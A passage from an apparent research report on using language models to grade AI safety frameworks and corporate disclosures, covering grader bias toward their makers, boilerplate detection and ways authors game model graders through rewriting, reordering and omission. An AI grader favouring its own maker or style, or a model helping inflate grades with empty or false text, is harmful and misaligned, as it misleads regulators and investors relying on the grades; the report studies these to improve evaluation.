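Gemini, which neither company made, gives the framework 1 point more under Anthropic's name than under OpenAI's, which could reflect Anthropic's reputation. Claude's gap is 4 points, so 3 of them are specific to Claude. Measured from the scores without names and compared with Gemini, Claude adds 2 points for Anthropic's name and takes off 1 for OpenAI's, while GPT does the reverse.

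A real test would need many frameworks, several uninvolved models and repeated runs. A rerun typically changes a total by about 1.4 points, according to the estimate in the previous section. Averaging ten runs of each version would cut that to about 0.4 points, which is small enough for a shift of 2 points to be detectable.

The test should also record the score for each criterion separately. On the scale that Stelling and colleagues used, a framework gets 10% for barely mentioning something. If a framework with no whistleblowing policy scores 0% on that criterion without a company name and 10% with Anthropic's name, the model is probably giving credit for information from outside the document. A similar rise on every criterion would look more like a halo effect.

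Swapping names leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so it wouldn't detect a preference for familiar writing. Detecting that requires an outside reference for the scores. *Play Favorites* (2025) proposes comparing a model's scores for its own work with those of an independent judge, such as a human expert, while allowing for differences in how strictly they grade. Applied to safety frameworks, this would show whether Claude scores Anthropic's higher than experts' grades would predict, even with the company's name removed.

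The main limit of removing names is that a model may recognize a framework anyway. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that models can work out masked names and dates in financial text from very little context. Frameworks contain plenty of clues, such as "AI Safety Levels" in Anthropic's and "Critical Capability Levels" in Google DeepMind's. If Claude recognizes Anthropic's framework without the name, removing the name will hardly change the score, even if Claude is biased.

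Swapped names could also lead a model to infer that it is being tested. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, telling models that they were being evaluated reduced their bias on average. Researchers could ask each model afterward which company wrote the document, and analyze the grades separately when it guessed correctly. They could also have experts write new frameworks and put different companies' names on them. These would be less realistic, but they would not have appeared in any model's training data.

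### Which remedies help

Masking names is easy, but it can remove useful information. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini read earnings calls from after its training period and estimate the risk of a credit downgrade. Its estimates were less accurate when software had masked names, numbers and places. A plan to lay off 10,000 people, for instance, may suggest trouble at a struggling retailer but discipline at a profitable technology company. About 59% of the lost accuracy came from the model interpreting the same passage differently, and the rest from changes in which evidence it used.

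When a model grades what a document commits a company to, masking is meant to keep the company's reputation from affecting the grade. But the mask should leave numbers visible, since danger thresholds and deadlines are part of the commitment. It's also safer to remove a name than to ask the model to ignore it. When Betley and colleagues told the coding agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment, Claude Code's bias disappeared but Codex's did not. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed the bias in both.

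Scoring one criterion at a time reduces the halo effect. In Sunkavalli's test of six cheap models, it cut the median correlation between residuals from 0.31 to 0.16. However, Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when models saw one criterion at a time, and in RAND's tests GPT-4.1 was usually most accurate with the whole rubric in one prompt. Separate prompts also don't reduce the influence of a company's reputation if each one includes its name. They make most sense for a grader that publishes a score for each criterion and has checked on a sample that they don't lower accuracy.

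Excluding a company's own model from grading that company removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it can create a new bias. Suppose Claude scores every framework 9 points lower than GPT and Gemini do. A framework that gets 40 from the other two averages 37 across all three. If Claude is excluded only when grading Anthropic, Anthropic gets 40 while an equally good competitor that doesn't make a grading model gets 37. Evaluators should correct for each model's severity before excluding any.

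If a company's own model is excluded, the remaining models may come from competitors, and GPT-5.5's lower scores for work labeled as another model's suggest that this could also bias the grade. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five models reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. For AI companies' frameworks, the best option for now is to mask the names, use models from several makers, correct for how harshly each model grades, and publish each company's grade with and without its own model.

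## Whether models can tell commitments from boilerplate

Once a grader has masked the company's name, the grade should depend on what the text commits the company to. Some of the text is boilerplate, which is generic wording that commits the company to nothing, could appear in any organization's document, and can't be checked later. A grader that gives boilerplate the same credit as a firm promise will rank companies by how much they write.

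### What boilerplate lacks

A checkable commitment names someone who must act, a threshold that triggers the action, a date, and a consequence. Boilerplate lacks at least one of these and often all four.

Safety frameworks contain a lot of boilerplate. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say. Thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no way to measure them, and every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it will tolerate. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards without saying what the safeguards will be.

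In this table the quoted phrases are real, but the sentences around them and the checkable versions are invented:

| Vague sentence | What it leaves open | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| We "may consider" pausing development if risks are "severe". | Who decides, what counts as severe, how soon | If a model scores above 60% on our published bioweapons test, the chief risk officer will stop its training within 24 hours. |
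| We will strengthen security "as appropriate". | All four parts | Before the model's first use inside the company, the head of security will limit access to its files to 50 named employees. If an audit finds more, we will shut the model down. |
| We will keep risk at an "acceptable" level. | The threshold | We will not release a model if we estimate that it adds more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 100 people. |

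Companies have a reason for some of this vagueness. Nobody knows exactly what future models will be able to do, so a company that commits to a number too early may be stuck with a bad one. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic, but it prevents outsiders from judging the company's response before a danger arises. A checkable promise can also be worthless. For example, a company could keep a promise to hold a ten-minute safety meeting every Monday without becoming any safer.

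Researchers have built similar scales for other corporate documents. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, had a model rate statements about AI in British companies' annual reports. Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, sorted companies' promises from when they first sold shares to the public. *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection* (2026) uses the A3CG dataset, which labels environmental claims by whether the company has acted on them.

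| Study | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaworski and Sutton | "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" | "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" | The company set aside £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with the EU AI Act by a stated date |
| Kannan and colleagues | "We strive to revolutionize sustainable living" | "We aim to expand into international markets" | The company will launch a named product in a named country by a stated quarter |
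| *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection* | "We aim to reduce our carbon footprint over the coming years" | The company plans to invest in renewable energy by 2026 | The company installed solar panels at all its factories in 2023 |

The third scale gives a plan with a date only the middle label, even though the plan is checkable, because the company hasn't carried it out yet. Safety frameworks mostly describe what a company will do, so the first two scales suit them better.

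Jaworski and Sutton had Gemini 3 Flash classify passages from 9,821 British reports, and the results suggest that boilerplate is common. The share of reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports had AI risk disclosures that counted as substantive.

The first of these figures is more reliable than the second. In a check on 474 passages, the model found 97% of the passages that a human annotator considered to be about AI risk, and 82% of its risk labels were correct. These percentages somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because humans considered its answers when settling the final labels. The validation results include no such figures for the boilerplate rating.

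### How software looks for greenwashing

Researchers who study greenwashing have worked on this problem for longer than anyone in AI safety. Calamai, Balalau and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Greenwashing*, reviewed 61 studies of how software can detect it in text. Together, the studies suggest a series of steps:

1. Find the passages about climate.
2. Keep those in which the company makes a claim about its own products, actions or plans.
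3. Classify each claim as specific or vague.
4. Calculate the share of the company's commitments that are vague, which researchers call cheap talk.
5. Compare that share with other data, such as the company's emissions or its press coverage.

Suppose a report contains 40 commitments, of which 26 are vague. Its share of cheap talk is 65%. The company could cut this to 42% by deleting 16 of the vague commitments, without adding any specific ones. A measure like this therefore has to be paired with a measure of how much the company discloses, or it will reward companies for disclosing less.

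The best-known cheap talk index used ClimateBERT, a small language model further trained on climate texts. Results from the index suggested that large emitters disclose more about climate and that companies with bad press engage in more cheap talk. ClimateBERT is now mostly of historical interest because it needed a new set of labeled examples for each question. Newer systems use a general model with written instructions (as Jaworski and Sutton did), one model trained on many tasks at once, or a model that searches the company's other documents for evidence.

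People disagree about what counts as specific, a problem that ClimateBERT exposed and newer systems haven't solved. The annotators who labeled ClimateBERT's training examples had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.17 on specificity. ClimateBERT scored 77% on this task, close to much simpler methods, while similar models scored above 80% on most other properties of green claims. With labels this noisy, a model that reached 85% might be better at recognizing vagueness, or it might only be better at imitating these particular annotators.

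Narrower questions could help. A grader could ask who must act, by when, what triggers the action, and what follows, and require a quotation for each answer, rather than ask whether the passage is specific. Two people who disagree about whether a promise is specific overall may still agree that it has no deadline. This would need to be tested first, since the explicit counting rule for earnings calls made models agree less.

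### Few proven cases

Greenwashing is a mismatch between what a company says and what it does, which a grader usually can't detect from the text alone. It differs from boilerplate because a claim can be specific and still false. The vaguest claims are the hardest to disprove. For example, no regulator could show that a company does not "strive to revolutionize sustainable living".

Researchers need verified cases of greenwashing to test whether software can detect it, but Calamai and colleagues conclude that no dataset of such cases exists. They attribute this to vague definitions, evidence that is often spread over several documents, the expertise needed to judge it, and the risk that a company will sue researchers who publicly accuse it. Most studies therefore test software on substitutes, such as whether a text is about climate or sounds too positive. Calamai and colleagues warn that without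 real cases, a prediction of greenwashing is "unfounded at best, and misleading or even defamatory at worst".

There is no large dataset of greenwashing verdicts, but *EmeraldMind* (Kaoukis, Koufopoulos and colleagues, 2025) used a small one called GreenClaims, which takes its verdicts from news reports and from regulators such as Britain's Advertising Standards Authority. Matching company reports could be found for 51 of its 91 claims. Given only the claim, a definition of greenwashing and some examples, the model gave a verdict on 16 of the 51 and was right every time. When it also had evidence from company reports, it gave a verdict on 39 and was right about 36. The added evidence led the model to give many more verdicts with only slightly lower accuracy.

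Because real cases of greenwashing are rare, a detector can do well in tests and badly in use. In an example from Calamai and colleagues, a classifier catches 90% of greenwashing passages and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 50 of 1,000 passages are greenwashing, it will catch 45 of them and wrongly flag 95 others. Researchers often report an F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases caught. This classifier's F1 is 90% on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of passage, but 47% on these 1,000 passages.

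Models can also label too many claims as misleading. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025) compared small open models with three research assistants on 1,000 social media ads about climate. The models flagged far more of the ads as political greenwashing than the assistants did.

SaferAI's published scores could be used in a similar way to test models on safety frameworks. They are one team's judgments, but they cover the documents that matter here.

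### Scores on recent benchmarks

The largest recent benchmark is ESGU-Bench, which Lee and Kim (2026), in *ESGPT*, assembled from 21 existing tasks with 9,514 questions. The tasks include spotting commitments and judging the evidence for a claim. These are the best results on ESGU-Bench and three other tests:

| Test | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| ESGU-Bench | 21 tasks on ESG texts | 67.0% correct |
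| IPO claims | Find the company's claims in a full filing | F1 of 27.6% |
| IPO claims | Sort claims that people have already found into five topics | 76.6% correct |
| GreenClaims | Decide whether a claim is greenwashing (51 claims) | 70.6% correct |
| EmeraldData | The same, for 620 claims written by a model from news articles | 62.6% correct |

In the last two tests, a refusal to give a verdict counts as wrong. EmeraldData is weaker evidence than GreenClaims because the same model wrote the claims and labeled them.

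These scores are probably lower than the best current models would get. The ESGU-Bench results don't include the strongest models of late 2026, and Kannan and colleagues mostly tested small or cheap models. A small model that Lee and Kim trained for ESG texts won on ESGU-Bench, beating GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro overall and doing best of all on commitments.

The two IPO results show that models do much better when they are given a claim than when they have to find it in a long document, and this gap matters more than the level of either result. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the best F1 for finding claims, found 66% of the claims that human annotators had marked. But although the instructions told models to skip boilerplate, only 17% of the passages it picked out matched a marked claim. Some of the other passages may have been real claims, since a claim counted only if at least two of three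 annotators had marked it, but the gap is still clear.

Safety frameworks make this easier because they are far shorter than IPO filings, which average about 208,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). But they also make it harder, because claims about governance and company culture are a large part of any safety framework, and nine of the ten models were worst at finding those. GPT-6 Luna, for example, found 80% of the claims about market opportunities and 45% of those about governance and culture.

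### Mistakes in both directions

Lee and Kim describe two mistakes that a grader of safety frameworks could easily make. One involves a passage that cites a United Nations report on what it would take to limit global warming, such as phasing out coal and switching to electric transport. Nobody in the passage, including the company, commits to doing any of this. All five models in the comparison still classified the passage as being about climate commitments and actions, because they relied on its vocabulary. A safety framework that summarizes what governments or researchers recommend could earn undeserved credit in the same way.

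The other passage describes a company's safety training. Workers may do safety-critical tasks unsupervised only after designated assessors have tested them and signed off. The benchmark counts this as a commitment, but GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and two DeepSeek models labeled it as not one, apparently because it contains no phrase like "we commit to". The passage specifies who decides and what happens to workers who haven't passed, which makes it easier to check than many explicit promises. A strict reader could still agree with the models, since it describes current practice and contains no promise about the future. Models that grade this way could deny deserved credit to a safety framework that says "only staff who have passed a background check can copy the model".

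Lee and Kim chose these examples to illustrate their argument, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes are. They do suggest that a prompt should have the model identify whose commitment a passage describes and should specify whether an established practice counts as a commitment.

Models can also accept general text as evidence for a specific criterion. Lee and Kim had two models use a 2016 report by the oil company Petrobras to answer standard questions about climate disclosure. SusGen-GPT, a model built for writing sustainability reports, cited the company's anti-corruption program as evidence that the board oversees climate risk, because the program "likely includes" such risks. In one answer, it also wrote both that Petrobras discloses its indirect emissions and that the report has no explicit data on them. Lee and Kim's own model more often answered that the report did not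 address climate specifically. A lenient grader of safety frameworks could likewise treat an ordinary audit committee as oversight of dangerous AI capabilities.

### Whether models agree more when naming a standard is enough

In Kokubu's study of Japanese companies, agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was about twice as high for alignment with outside standards as for emission targets or tracking of progress. Kokubu's explanation is that a reference to a standard is easy to spot, while models have more room to differ on whether a target is specific enough.

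The explanation is plausible, and older research supports it. Calamai and colleagues found that software can identify the topic of a climate text almost perfectly, and that a keyword search alone does about 80% as well. Recognizing the name of a standard is a similar task.

But the rank correlations in the same study were similar for all three criteria, which doesn't fit so well with the idea that models judge alignment with standards more consistently. If they did, they should also have agreed more on which companies were best aligned, but they agreed more only on how high the scores should be.

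Kappa also depends on how widely the scores are spread. Suppose two models rate ten companies and differ by one point on four of them, twice in each direction. If each model gives five 4s and five 5s, kappa is 0.20. If each gives two 2s, two 3s, three 4s and three 5s, the same amount of disagreement produces a kappa of 0.83. (These figures use Kokubu's version of kappa, which squares the gaps between the models' scores.) A wider spread of scores on the standards criterion could therefore explain part of its higher kappa.

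The figures also need some caution because at least one of Kokubu's numbers for Toyota must be wrong. Toyota's average is listed as 5.00 out of 5, which requires every model to have given it a 5 on every criterion, but the results also show some disagreement among the models about Toyota.

The study also recorded which passages each model cited. The models' citations overlapped by 0.61 on average, where 1 would mean they all cited the same passages. So models can agree on a score and still base it partly on different evidence. Kokubu had already selected 20 to 30 relevant passages per company, so the overlap would probably be lower if the models had to search whole reports.

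Graders could agree perfectly on whether a document names a standard and still learn little about what the company will do. For example, a company can write that its safety framework is "consistent with" the EU's Code of Practice without saying which of the Code's measures it will carry out.

### What generic text does to a score

Calamai and colleagues cite several studies in which companies that wrote more ESG text, or used more complex language, tended to get better ratings. Good companies may have more to report, or analysts may reward the writing itself. In one of the studies, companies with environmental violations published longer, more positive and less readable reports than companies with clean records, which casts some doubt on the first explanation.

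These are correlations between companies, which differ in many other ways. Gun (2026), in *From Prompt to Variable*, got closer to an experiment by keeping the models' answers fixed and changing only what counted. The models had read 8,987 annual reports by American companies and listed the economic shocks that each company said had affected it. They could choose from 42 named events, such as the 2008 financial crisis, or use a catch-all label for anything else. For the model with the largest changes, the share of reports that mentioned a shock depended heavily on the rules:

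| Sections counted | Named events only | Catch-all label included |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | 33.7% | 69.0% |
| Risk factors, business description and management's discussion | 45.6% | 89.4% |

Counting two more sections added 12 to 20 percentage points, and counting the catch-all label added 35 to 44. Two other models checked a sample of the records and found that only 25% to 44% fully met the definition of a shock. Records with the catch-all label met it less often than those with a named event. No human checked these judgments, but they suggest that the catch-all label added many weak records.

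The choice of rules reversed a conclusion. Under the narrowest rules, companies with a shock were about 3 percentage points less likely than others to show signs of trouble with their loan terms, but under the broadest rules they were about 5 points more likely.

For a grader of safety frameworks, the effect of generic text depends on how it combines passages. Suppose a framework has two substantive passages and one generic passage about incident reporting, and the company adds four more generic ones:

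| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The best passage counts | Substantive | Substantive |
| The most common rating counts | Substantive | Boilerplate |
| The share of vague passages counts | 33% vague | 71% vague |
| Any mention counts | Full credit | Full credit |

Xu and colleagues used a version of the first rule by giving each AI model the highest score any of its documents earned. Under this rule, padding can't hurt a company but can't help it much, because generic passages score low. Jaworski and Sutton applied the second rule to annual reports, so their 4.3% excludes reports whose few substantive passages on AI risk are outnumbered by generic ones. The second and third rules discourage padding, but they can penalize a company for repeating itself in an introduction or summary.

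The first rule seems best for safety frameworks, as long as the grader also looks for exceptions elsewhere in the document. Four vague sentences next to a firm promise don't cancel it unless one of them lets the company ignore it.

### Graders that count mentions

A grader that records only whether a document mentions a topic, as the Atlas's website rule does, rewards coverage. In the 2025 British data, such a grader would credit 643 reports with disclosing AI risk, while a grader that required substance would credit about 67.

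A model that couldn't tell commitments from boilerplate would struggle to tell companies apart once they had all learned which topics to cover. *Discourse vs emissions* (Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq, 2025) studied climate disclosures by 828 American companies and found widespread similarity in style, which it attributes to imitation. The tone of a company's text had little to do with whether the company had set numerical targets.

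Language models may write this weakness into a rubric unless someone intervenes. In *Chitchat with AI*, Hang, Shen and colleagues (2025) wanted to grade companies' answers to a climate questionnaire from 2010 to 2020. They first had models grade one company's answers without a rubric. When the models saw all the years together, the scores rose steadily over time. When they graded each year separately, the trend disappeared, so the models' standard for a good answer depended on what else was in the prompt.

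The team then had a model write a rubric for each year. The 2010 rubric has five criteria worth two points each, and a company can earn the first point on most of them with a bare mention, such as a reference to board oversight. A company that mentioned everything without committing to anything could score about 5 out of 10. The highest score any company received that year was 7.

A later rubric for all eleven years is stricter, with four points per criterion and usually one for a vague statement. Its published version has only the placeholder "Fill in scale as above" where the scale for the fifth criterion should be, which shows why a person should read a rubric before using it.

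The value of a bare mention varies enormously between rubrics:

| Rubric | Credit for a bare mention | Score for barely mentioning everything |
|---|---|---|
| AI Transparency Atlas, website version | All of it | 100% |
| Hang and colleagues, 2010 | Usually 1 point of 2 | About 50% |
| Hang and colleagues, all years | Usually 1 point of 4 | About 25% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 10% | 10% |

Even the strictest of these rubrics gives some credit for empty coverage. A safety framework that barely mentioned each of SaferAI's 65 criteria would score 10%, which is below the median of 18% but above the 8% that Cohere's framework received.

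## How authors can write for the grader

A company that knows how a grader works can change its wording to get a better grade. Companies did this long before language models could grade documents, because investment funds already used simpler software to read their financial reports.

### Companies already write for machines

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?*, studied about 325,000 annual and quarterly reports that American companies filed from 2004 to 2016. The website where companies file these reports logs every download. The researchers counted a download as automated if it came from a web crawler, or from an internet address that downloaded more than 50 companies' reports in a day. Automated downloads grew from 39% of the total in 2003 to 78% in 2016, and five of the ten heaviest downloaders were hedge funds known for computer-driven trading.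 A company whose past reports had many automated downloads could expect many machine readers for its next report.

Much of this software judged a report's tone by counting negative words. The usual word list came from a general psychology dictionary developed at Harvard, which counts terms such as "liability" as negative even though they are neutral in financial reports. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in finance, and it became the leading list for trading algorithms.

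If companies write for machines, those with many machine readers should have started avoiding the words on the new list after 2011, but not the words on the Harvard list, which they had no new reason to avoid. The reports fit this prediction. Companies with many automated downloads and companies with few showed similar trends in their use of the two sets of words until 2011, and the trends diverged afterward. After 2011, a one-standard-deviation increase in expected automated downloads was associated with about one fewer negative word from the new list per 1,000 words, compared with an average of 16, but with no similar drop in the Harvard words.

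The publication date makes a causal reading plausible. A company with better news would use fewer negative words from both lists, and a slow change in corporate style would have started before 2011. It's also hard to predict when a finance paper will appear in print, so the date is unlikely to coincide with another change that affected only companies with many machine readers. The cutoff is somewhat imprecise because a draft of the list had been online since 2009, but few researchers cited it before 2011.

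Cao and colleagues also list the words whose use fell most, such as "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined". This list is weaker evidence because it compares all reports from before and after 2011, and companies had more bad news to report around the 2008 financial crisis.

The published version, *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), adds a second event, the arrival of the language model BERT in 2018, which also supports the causal interpretation. Companies adapted more if they needed outside funding or faced a lower risk of lawsuits.

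Some of this adaptation is harmless. Companies with more machine readers also labeled their tables more clearly and made numbers easier to extract. According to USTP's *Study: AI-Optimised Reporting*, annual reports published as web pages appear in ChatGPT's answers three times as often as PDFs do, and ChatGPT describes the web pages more accurately. USTP, an Austrian university, ran the study with a business school and the reporting agency nexxar. The study covered 20 European companies and more than 2,500 prompts, according to IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* (2026).

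Other changes can make a document worse. Loughran and McDonald also listed words that express certainty, such as "must" and "always", and words that express doubt, such as "could" and "possibly". Companies with many machine readers cut back on both after 2011. A safety framework needs both kinds of word to make firm promises and admit what the company doesn't know. A grader that scores documents by counting words could push companies to remove these words.

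### Rewriting climate answers for a model grader

A language model is harder to game than a word list, but a company can use another language model to rewrite its disclosures. Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) tested this on climate disclosures in *Judging It, Washing It*. They built a grader, checked that it could recognize good answers, and then tried to fool it.

The answers came from the 2022 questionnaire of CDP, a non-profit that asks companies about their climate record every year. In it, 1,416 European companies described their emission targets and progress toward them. CDP put 147 of them on its A-List of climate leaders. Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate each answer from 1 to 5. They also had it compare answers in pairs, which scores each answer from 0 to 100 by how often it is likely to beat 24 randomly chosen others. Because pairwise comparison costs more, they used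 it only for the A-List companies and 147 others.

Both methods partly separated A-List companies from the others. With either method, the share of A-List companies above the best possible cutoff was about 44 percentage points higher than the share of other companies. Perfect separation was unlikely because CDP also uses dozens of other questions to choose the A-List. Including one example of a top answer in the prompt improved the ratings, but describing what each score means did not.

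The methods differed much more in how widely they spread the scores. Most ratings were close to 3 or 4, while the pairwise scores covered the whole scale.

Chuang and colleagues then took 100 companies that were not on the A-List and had GPT-4o mini rewrite their answers to make them sound greener and more specific. One version had to keep the facts and the length, one had to keep only the facts, and one had no limits. In this table, the gap is the average distance that the 100 companies' scores would have to move to match the A-List's scores:

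| Version | Average rating (1 to 5) | Gap to A-List | Average pairwise score (0 to 100) | Gap to A-List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 0.68 | 48.2 | 24 |
| Facts and length fixed | 3.20 | 0.44 | 50.8 | 18 |
| Facts fixed | 3.52 | 0.12 | 58.7 | 11 |
| No limits | 3.59 | 0.08 | 61.8 | 8 |

Rewriting the answers raised their ratings by 0.24 to 0.63 points, when the original gap with the climate leaders' answers was 0.68 points. Rewrites that kept the facts fixed but could be longer raised the average by 0.56 points, which closed about 82% of the gap. An investor using the ratings to find climate leaders could hardly have told the rewritten answers from the real leaders' answers.

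Pairwise comparison held up better against the same rewrites, mainly because it started with a wider gap. The rewrites closed 13 points of its 24-point gap, leaving almost half. As a share of the scale, the two gaps shrank by about the same amount, so the pairwise grader was not much more resistant to the rewrites.

Pairwise comparison does have another advantage because, as Hang and colleagues point out, it gives scores a common baseline, which they lack when a model grades answers one at a time. If every company polished its answers equally, individual ratings would rise while the average pairwise score stayed at 50, but that average would also stay at 50 if every company really improved.

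### What the rewrites changed

One company had written, in poor English, that it aimed to use 25% less refrigeration gas. When the model had to keep the facts and length the same, it corrected the grammar and called the target strategic. When it had to keep only the facts the same, it added that the company was installing advanced energy-efficient technologies, which the original didn't mention. With no limits, it added that the company had already cut its use by 10%.

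The rewriter was told to keep the facts but often didn't. Several of the supposedly accurate versions contained invented figures and actions, so the rise to 3.52 overstates what a truthful rewrite could achieve. The version with fixed facts and length seems to contain the fewest inventions, so it is the best estimate of the effect of style alone. Even in that version, some rewrites replaced useful information with platitudes.

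Longer rewrites scored higher, by about 0.125 points for every 10% of added length. But when Chuang and colleagues doubled the length of answers by pasting each one in twice, most ratings fell. So the grader gave higher scores for new material, some of which was empty or false, rather than for length itself.

Weak answers gained the most. Some that started between 1 and 2 rose by up to about two points, but few rewrites scored much above 4. Part of those gains may be deserved, since a grader should understand a clearly written target better than a garbled one. No expert checked which increases were mistakes.

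The same small model from 2024 also did both the writing and the grading, so it may have given its own style higher scores. On the other hand, the rewriter had no access to the grader's scores, while a real company could try many drafts and submit the one that scored highest.

### Tests with newer models

Tests on scientific papers suggest that newer models are still open to influence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, used 120 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper many times, changing one aspect of its style in one direction, with instructions to preserve the methods and findings. Five models then reviewed all the versions. These are the average changes in the overall score:

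| What the rewrite changed | More of it | Less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favorable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Confidence about what is new | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Sophisticated vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Confident claims and emphasis on good results raised scores, while fancy vocabulary made almost no difference. A paper that described its novelty more cautiously lost 0.35 points, which is a problem for honest authors. A safety framework that openly states the limits of its tests could lose points in the same way.

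Making all six changes at once raised scores substantially when Opus 4.8 did the rewriting but hardly at all when GPT-5.5 did. After any rewrite, scores tended to rise for papers that a model had first scored low and fall for papers it had scored high. Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not consistently make them less sensitive to style.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tried a simpler method that any author could use. They gave a model a paper and an AI review of it and asked for a rewrite. Across 60 papers, rewriting once raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 on a scale of 1 to 10. The review may not have been essential, because Li and colleagues found that rewriting with a reviewer's feedback didn't reliably beat rewriting a second time without it.

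Baumann and colleagues found a rise of about 5% of the scale, close to the 6% that the climate answers gained when facts and length were held fixed. A 6-point rise on SaferAI's scale would lift the median safety framework from 18% to 24%, level with G42 in third place. This estimate is rough because no published study seems to have tried rewriting safety frameworks, and a rubric with 65 criteria may be harder to influence than a single overall score.

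### Honest and dishonest ways to raise a grade

Authors can raise a grade by explaining the facts better, by adding empty polish, by leaving out bad news or by lying. Suppose a company's draft framework contains this clumsy sentence: "Bio tests done on all models, for one the finish was two weeks after release." Here are four invented rewrites:

| Kind of change | Rewritten text | Can someone who reads only the final document detect it? |
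|---|---|---|
| Honest clarification | We test every model for bioweapons risk. We finished testing one model two weeks after its release. | There is nothing to catch |
| Empty polish | Our world-class experts rigorously test every model for bioweapons risk. We finished testing one model two weeks after its release. | Yes, because the added words contain nothing checkable |
| Selective omission | We test every model for bioweapons risk. | Only if the rubric asks when the tests finish |
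| False claim | We test every model for bioweapons risk before its release. | No, unless another passage contradicts it |

**Style without substance.** Models don't always notice, as a reader can, when good style hides poor substance. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, graded other models' answers to a Polish legal exam. It broadly agreed with the human examiners about style but overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses they found. It gave the best answer 90 points and a much worse one 85.

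**Selective omission.** A company can leave information out or put it where a model is likely to miss it. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies now draft filings so that AI models will miss or play down unwelcome information. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has students practice this in class. They are allowed to reorder a filing's sections but not rewrite them. Reordering alone can bias the result because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias. A person who reads the whole document can find misplaced information but not omitted information.

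*Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* provides some evidence that AI readers make companies say less. The study compared companies followed by financial analysts with technical backgrounds, who are more likely to use AI, with companies that had no such analysts. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the number of earnings forecasts and similar predictions issued by the first group fell relative to the second group, by 19.8% of the average rate.

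The proposed explanation is that a model may invent a figure when a company publishes none. Investors would then find it harder to notice that the company hadn't published a forecast, and they would trust real forecasts less because any forecast a model reports might be invented. Both effects would give companies more reason to withhold forecasts. However, AI may also have made these companies' earnings harder to predict, which would be another reason to publish fewer forecasts. A grader can remove the advantage of withholding information by requiring a quotation for every point it awards.

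**False claims.** As with greenwashing, catching a false claim usually takes evidence from outside the document.

A document can also contain text that is aimed at the model rather than at human readers.

### Defenses and what they cost

Chuang and colleagues' prompt already told the model to ignore length and irrelevant information, and strict instructions didn't reliably help in Li and colleagues' tests either. Changing what companies must submit and what earns points seems more promising than warning the model.

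Keeping the rubric secret makes it harder for companies to write for the grader. But it also keeps honest companies from learning what to disclose and makes grades hard to challenge. The secrecy may not last either, since a company can grade its own drafts with the same commercial models and see which changes raise the grade. Cao and colleagues make a similar point about trading algorithms, whose rules companies can partly work out from the results.

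For a regulator, publishing the criteria is the better choice. It could still keep the exact prompt and choice of models private until the grades are out, which would make it harder to tailor a document to a particular model. Publishing does the most harm when authors can easily meet the criteria without changing what their organization does, for example by avoiding the words on a list.

A grader can require something checkable for every point, such as a figure or a link to test results. Wan and colleagues tightened the Transparency Index in this way for 2025. Earlier editions gave a point for describing a model's capabilities, even in terms as broad as "text generation". Companies must now say which capabilities they specifically trained the model for, and a test must come with its code and prompts to count as reproducible.

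Under this rule, only AI21 Labs and IBM earned the point for reproducible capability tests, and only IBM earned it for risk tests. The rule gives almost no credit for polished writing without evidence, but some evidence is costly or risky to publish. Google, for example, argues that detailed figures on computing power would expose trade secrets. A strict rule can also penalize a company for lacking information that only a supplier has, so the index gives the point to a company that says it lacks the information and names the supplier.

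If a fixed format makes every company answer the same questions in the same order, a missing answer leaves a visible blank and companies have less room to bury bad news. A length limit also helps. In the climate test, it cut the average gain from rewriting from 0.56 points to 0.24, though part of the difference came from invented material in the longer versions.

But a format can produce stock answers. Anthropic's report for the Transparency Index uses the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 questions. Companies may also copy each other, as Hassani and colleagues think has happened with climate disclosures. Rewriting with AI could make disclosures even more alike, since the AI-rewritten papers in Baumann and colleagues' study were 6.5% more similar to each other than the originals. A format should leave space for risks that the questions don't cover.

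**Comparison with earlier versions.** Comparing a document with last year's can expose an omission that is invisible in the new one. Wan and colleagues found several:

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It trained its model on Microsoft Azure | No computing provider |
| AI21 Labs | The size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens) | No size |
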